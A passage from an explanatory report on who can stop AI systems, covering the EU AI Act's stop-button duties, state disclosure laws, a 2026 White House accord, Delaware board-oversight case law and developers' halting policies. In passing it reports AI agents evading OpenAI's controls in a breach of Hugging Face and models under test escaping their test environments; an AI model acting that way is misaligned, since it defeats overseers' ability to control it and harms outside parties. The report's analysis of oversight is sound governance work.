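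The AI Office may also be short of staff. A statement by the experts who led the drafting of the code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, called for 100 people in the office's safety unit and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. The experts wrote the code for about 5 to 15 companies, but the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that mark within a few years.

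### Stop buttons for high-risk systems

A separate part of the AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run medical devices. These duties depend on what the system is for, so they apply to a simple program that scores loan applications but usually not to a general chatbot.

The Act requires the provider, the company that supplies such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, those people must be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters because an intervention can leave a system in a worse condition, as Knight Capital's did. Article 14 also requires that overseers can understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust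 a machine's answer too readily.

The organisation that uses the system, the deployer, chooses the overseers. *Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires them to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't specify how senior they must be, so a night-shift clerk could qualify if her employer had trained her and given her the power to stop the system.

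For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it does not require two people to interrupt the system. Toyota's assembly lines have a similar imbalance, since one worker can initiate a stop.

Suppose a bank uses a supplier's system to score loan applications, and the system suddenly starts rejecting nearly everyone over 60. Several people have a duty or a power to act, but each can stop only part of the problem.

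| Who | What they must or may do | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's overseer | Interrupt the system | Scoring at that bank |
| The bank | Suspend use and tell the supplier and the regulator | Scoring at that bank, until the repair |
| The supplier | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | Scoring at every bank that uses it |
| The Commission | Ask the developer of the underlying model to withdraw it, if the model poses a systemic risk | Every product built on the model |

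*Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, sets out the bank's duties. The supplier's duties come from Article 20 of the AI Act, which DATUREX's *Art. 20 AI Act* reproduces. A supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions". When one bank finds a problem, the other banks depend on how quickly it tells the supplier and the supplier tells them, so the supplier needs someone on duty who can act on one customer's report.

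Companies don't have to meet these duties yet, because a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. The delays are 16 months and one year respectively. Until the relevant date, no regulator can penalise a company under these articles for lacking a stop button.

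### Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states have mostly asked developers to publish their plans. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework.

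The law does not require a named officer, a board committee or a means of shutting a model down. A company could comply by honestly publishing a weak arrangement. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also give employees an anonymous channel for warnings and send officers and directors a summary at least every quarter. Through such a channel, the emails that two OpenAI employees sent to executives might also have reached the board. But a quarterly summary is too slow to help stop an agent that is out of control on a network.

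SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, with most categories involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach physically hurt nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the law unless the agents' evasion of OpenAI's controls showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", to make senior staff responsible for compliance, and to send the state an annual statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. That statement resembles the certificate that Knight's chief executive signed. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their use was.

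New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, and would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that moved it much closer to California's disclosure law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

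Illinois's SB 315 adds outside safety audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes many state laws that require transparency plans and incident reports, but mentions safety audits only for Illinois. An auditor can find that a company has no working way to stop its AI system, which a disclosure law alone might never reveal, but an audit doesn't give anyone the authority to order a stop. California moved towards audits in October 2026 with laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

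Courts have not yet shown how strict these laws are. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards it had promised in its own framework. OpenAI said it had complied. The dispute was about how to read the framework. Such disputes are likely to be common because the law lets each company write its own rules.

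### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had got out of their test environments. The companies promised four layers of control:

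- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

Of these, the board committee matters most for accountability. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the promise that the committee will "oversee and receive reports" from the internal teams and the auditors. These reports give it information that doesn't pass through the chief executive, which OpenAI's committee needed in July. The committee must also ensure that the company remedies any problems they find. But the accord doesn't mention pausing, withdrawing or shutting down a model, so a committee could argue that a problem can only be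 remedied by stopping the system, and management could argue that a patch would do.

The accord also has no test for whether a director is independent. This matters most at companies with a controlling owner, who can replace directors who displease him. When Grok was posting sexualised images in January 2026, Musk already had the authority to stop it. A committee of directors he could remove would have struggled to overrule him.

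The outside audits are just as loosely defined. The accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, because the accord does not specify who may carry them out or what independence requires. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring her business, but METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports her point about scope. It left out the May warnings because OpenAI had set the dates it covered.

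The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text states only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

The companies have since agreed on deadlines. On 3 December officials met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review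 compliance. If they keep to these dates, the committees will first meet about four months after the signing. That is fast for corporate governance, but the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the common standards they will audit against.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Pausing alone may therefore be legally safer for a company than agreeing with its rivals to pause, although Anthropic assumes in its policy that pausing alone may achieve little.

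### What Delaware courts expect of directors

Many American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware courts judge whether their directors have done their duty. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, shareholders have been able to sue directors who fail to monitor the company. They must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no attempt to set up a reporting system or by consciously ignoring warnings from the one they had. Poor judgment is not enough, and courts dismiss most of these claims early.

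*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that some of these lawsuits could succeed. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, temporarily closed its factories and laid off more than a third of its staff. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it.

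The directors replied that Blue Bell had followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because directors have to make a good faith effort to set up "a reasonable board-level system of monitoring and reporting" for the risks most central to the business. Food safety was one of those risks for Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. The court let the case proceed, and the parties later settled.

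The 2021 Boeing case is closer to the problem of stopping a system already in use. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Faulty sensor readings had led an automatic flight control system to push both planes' noses down. Boeing left the model in service for the 132 days between the crashes. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that staff complaints never reached the board, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem.

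The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, allowed the claim to proceed on both grounds. The directors had allegedly failed to set up a system for monitoring safety, and had then ignored the first crash as a warning. The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience. In both cases the judges ruled on allegations before any trial, so neither decision established what the directors had known.

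For a company whose main product is a powerful AI model, safety is very likely as central as it was for Boeing. The two decisions suggest that its board should have:

- a committee with safety in its written duties
- a fixed place for safety on its agenda, with minutes that record the discussion
- a rule that managers must report serious incidents to it between meetings
- a recorded decision after each major warning on whether the system should keep running

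The rule on reporting between meetings matters because AI incidents can develop quickly. A committee that met every three months might not have met between the first observation at OpenAI in May and the breach in July.

OpenAI's directors would probably have a good defence for the period before July, because they had a committee and the warnings apparently never reached it. Their position is weaker for anything that happens later, because they now know of a serious incident, as Boeing's directors did after the first crash, and a court would look at how they responded.

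The duty has limits. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the hacking of SolarWinds, a software company, partly because the directors had not allowed the company to break any law. Courts have been much more willing to find bad faith when a company broke safety rules than when it only took a business risk. By legally requiring a company to follow its own safety framework, disclosure laws such as SB 53 may therefore make it easier to sue directors who knowingly let the company ignore it.

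In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that officers too must watch for warnings in their own areas and report them upwards. A head of security who concealed an alert could in principle be liable to the company, though a plaintiff would still have to prove bad faith. Only shareholders can bring these suits, on the company's behalf. A user harmed by a faulty model, or a company such as Hugging Face, has to rely on other law.

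### Voluntary standards

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 as a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. One item, Govern 2.3, makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risks. Under another, Manage 2.4, organisations should have mechanisms, with responsibilities assigned and understood, "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" that perform in ways inconsistent with their intended use.

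Together, the two items describe most of what the incidents lacked: executives who decide how much risk to accept, someone who knows it is their job to switch the system off, and a switch that works. The word "understood" is useful because a company can assign a responsibility in a document its night staff have never read. But the framework gives no deadlines and does not rank the people involved, and NIST doesn't check whether anyone follows it. The framework's reference to intended use also fits a customer-service model better than a hacking test, where staff may see hacking as the intended use.

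In May 2026 six cyber security agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents. It too is advisory, so its influence will depend on whether customers, insurers and auditors start asking organisations to follow it.

### Halting conditions in developers' own policies

Most of these rules leave the details to companies, so much of what happens depends on the companies' own policies. Three such policies from 2025 can be compared with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

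| Developer | When it would halt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No general release until a safety case covers each critical capability level the model has reached | The "appropriate corporate governance body" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Executive officers or their delegates |
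| Meta, February 2025 | No release at the "high" risk level; stop development at "critical" | Senior leaders, after review by specialists |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a highly capable model without sufficient safeguards | Company leaders, on advice from an internal group, with a board committee overseeing |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay in two narrow situations, otherwise at its discretion | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer |

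Meta's policy had the most concrete trigger for stopping development. A model was at the critical level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophes on Meta's list, such as a major cyberattack on a well-protected company, and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model that gave significant help without making the attack possible was high risk, and Meta could keep developing it in private. The two levels are hard to tell apart because testers have to judge whether a capable attacker could have succeeded without the model.

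Microsoft's condition is broader, since it covers any risk under the policy that the company cannot sufficiently mitigate, but "sufficiently" leaves a lot to the decision-maker's judgment. Its reference to delegates could speed up decisions, because an executive officer could let a duty manager pause a model at night, though Microsoft doesn't say that its officers have done so.

Google DeepMind's policy requires the most evidence before release because it asks for a safety case. It also asks for one before some large-scale internal uses, which few early policies covered. But outsiders can't tell from the phrase "appropriate corporate governance body" who would make the decision. An earlier version of the policy named internal councils that might make it.

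All five policies leave the decision to senior people, and their conditions mostly concern a model's abilities before release, when a slow decision does the least harm. None of the five specifies which role can withdraw a running model outside working hours. The Code of Practice requires withdrawal when risks become unacceptable, so companies that signed it will have to decide who orders a withdrawal, even if their published policies don't mention it.

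Some of these promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's but rests on the same reasoning.

SB 53 gives all these documents some legal weight in California, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Companies that make firm commitments therefore run a greater risk of a penalty than those that make vague ones. For example, a company that commits to pausing a model within an hour of a confirmed data leak breaks its framework if it takes three hours. xAI has said only that it "may" shut a system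 down, which leaves the attorney general very little to enforce.
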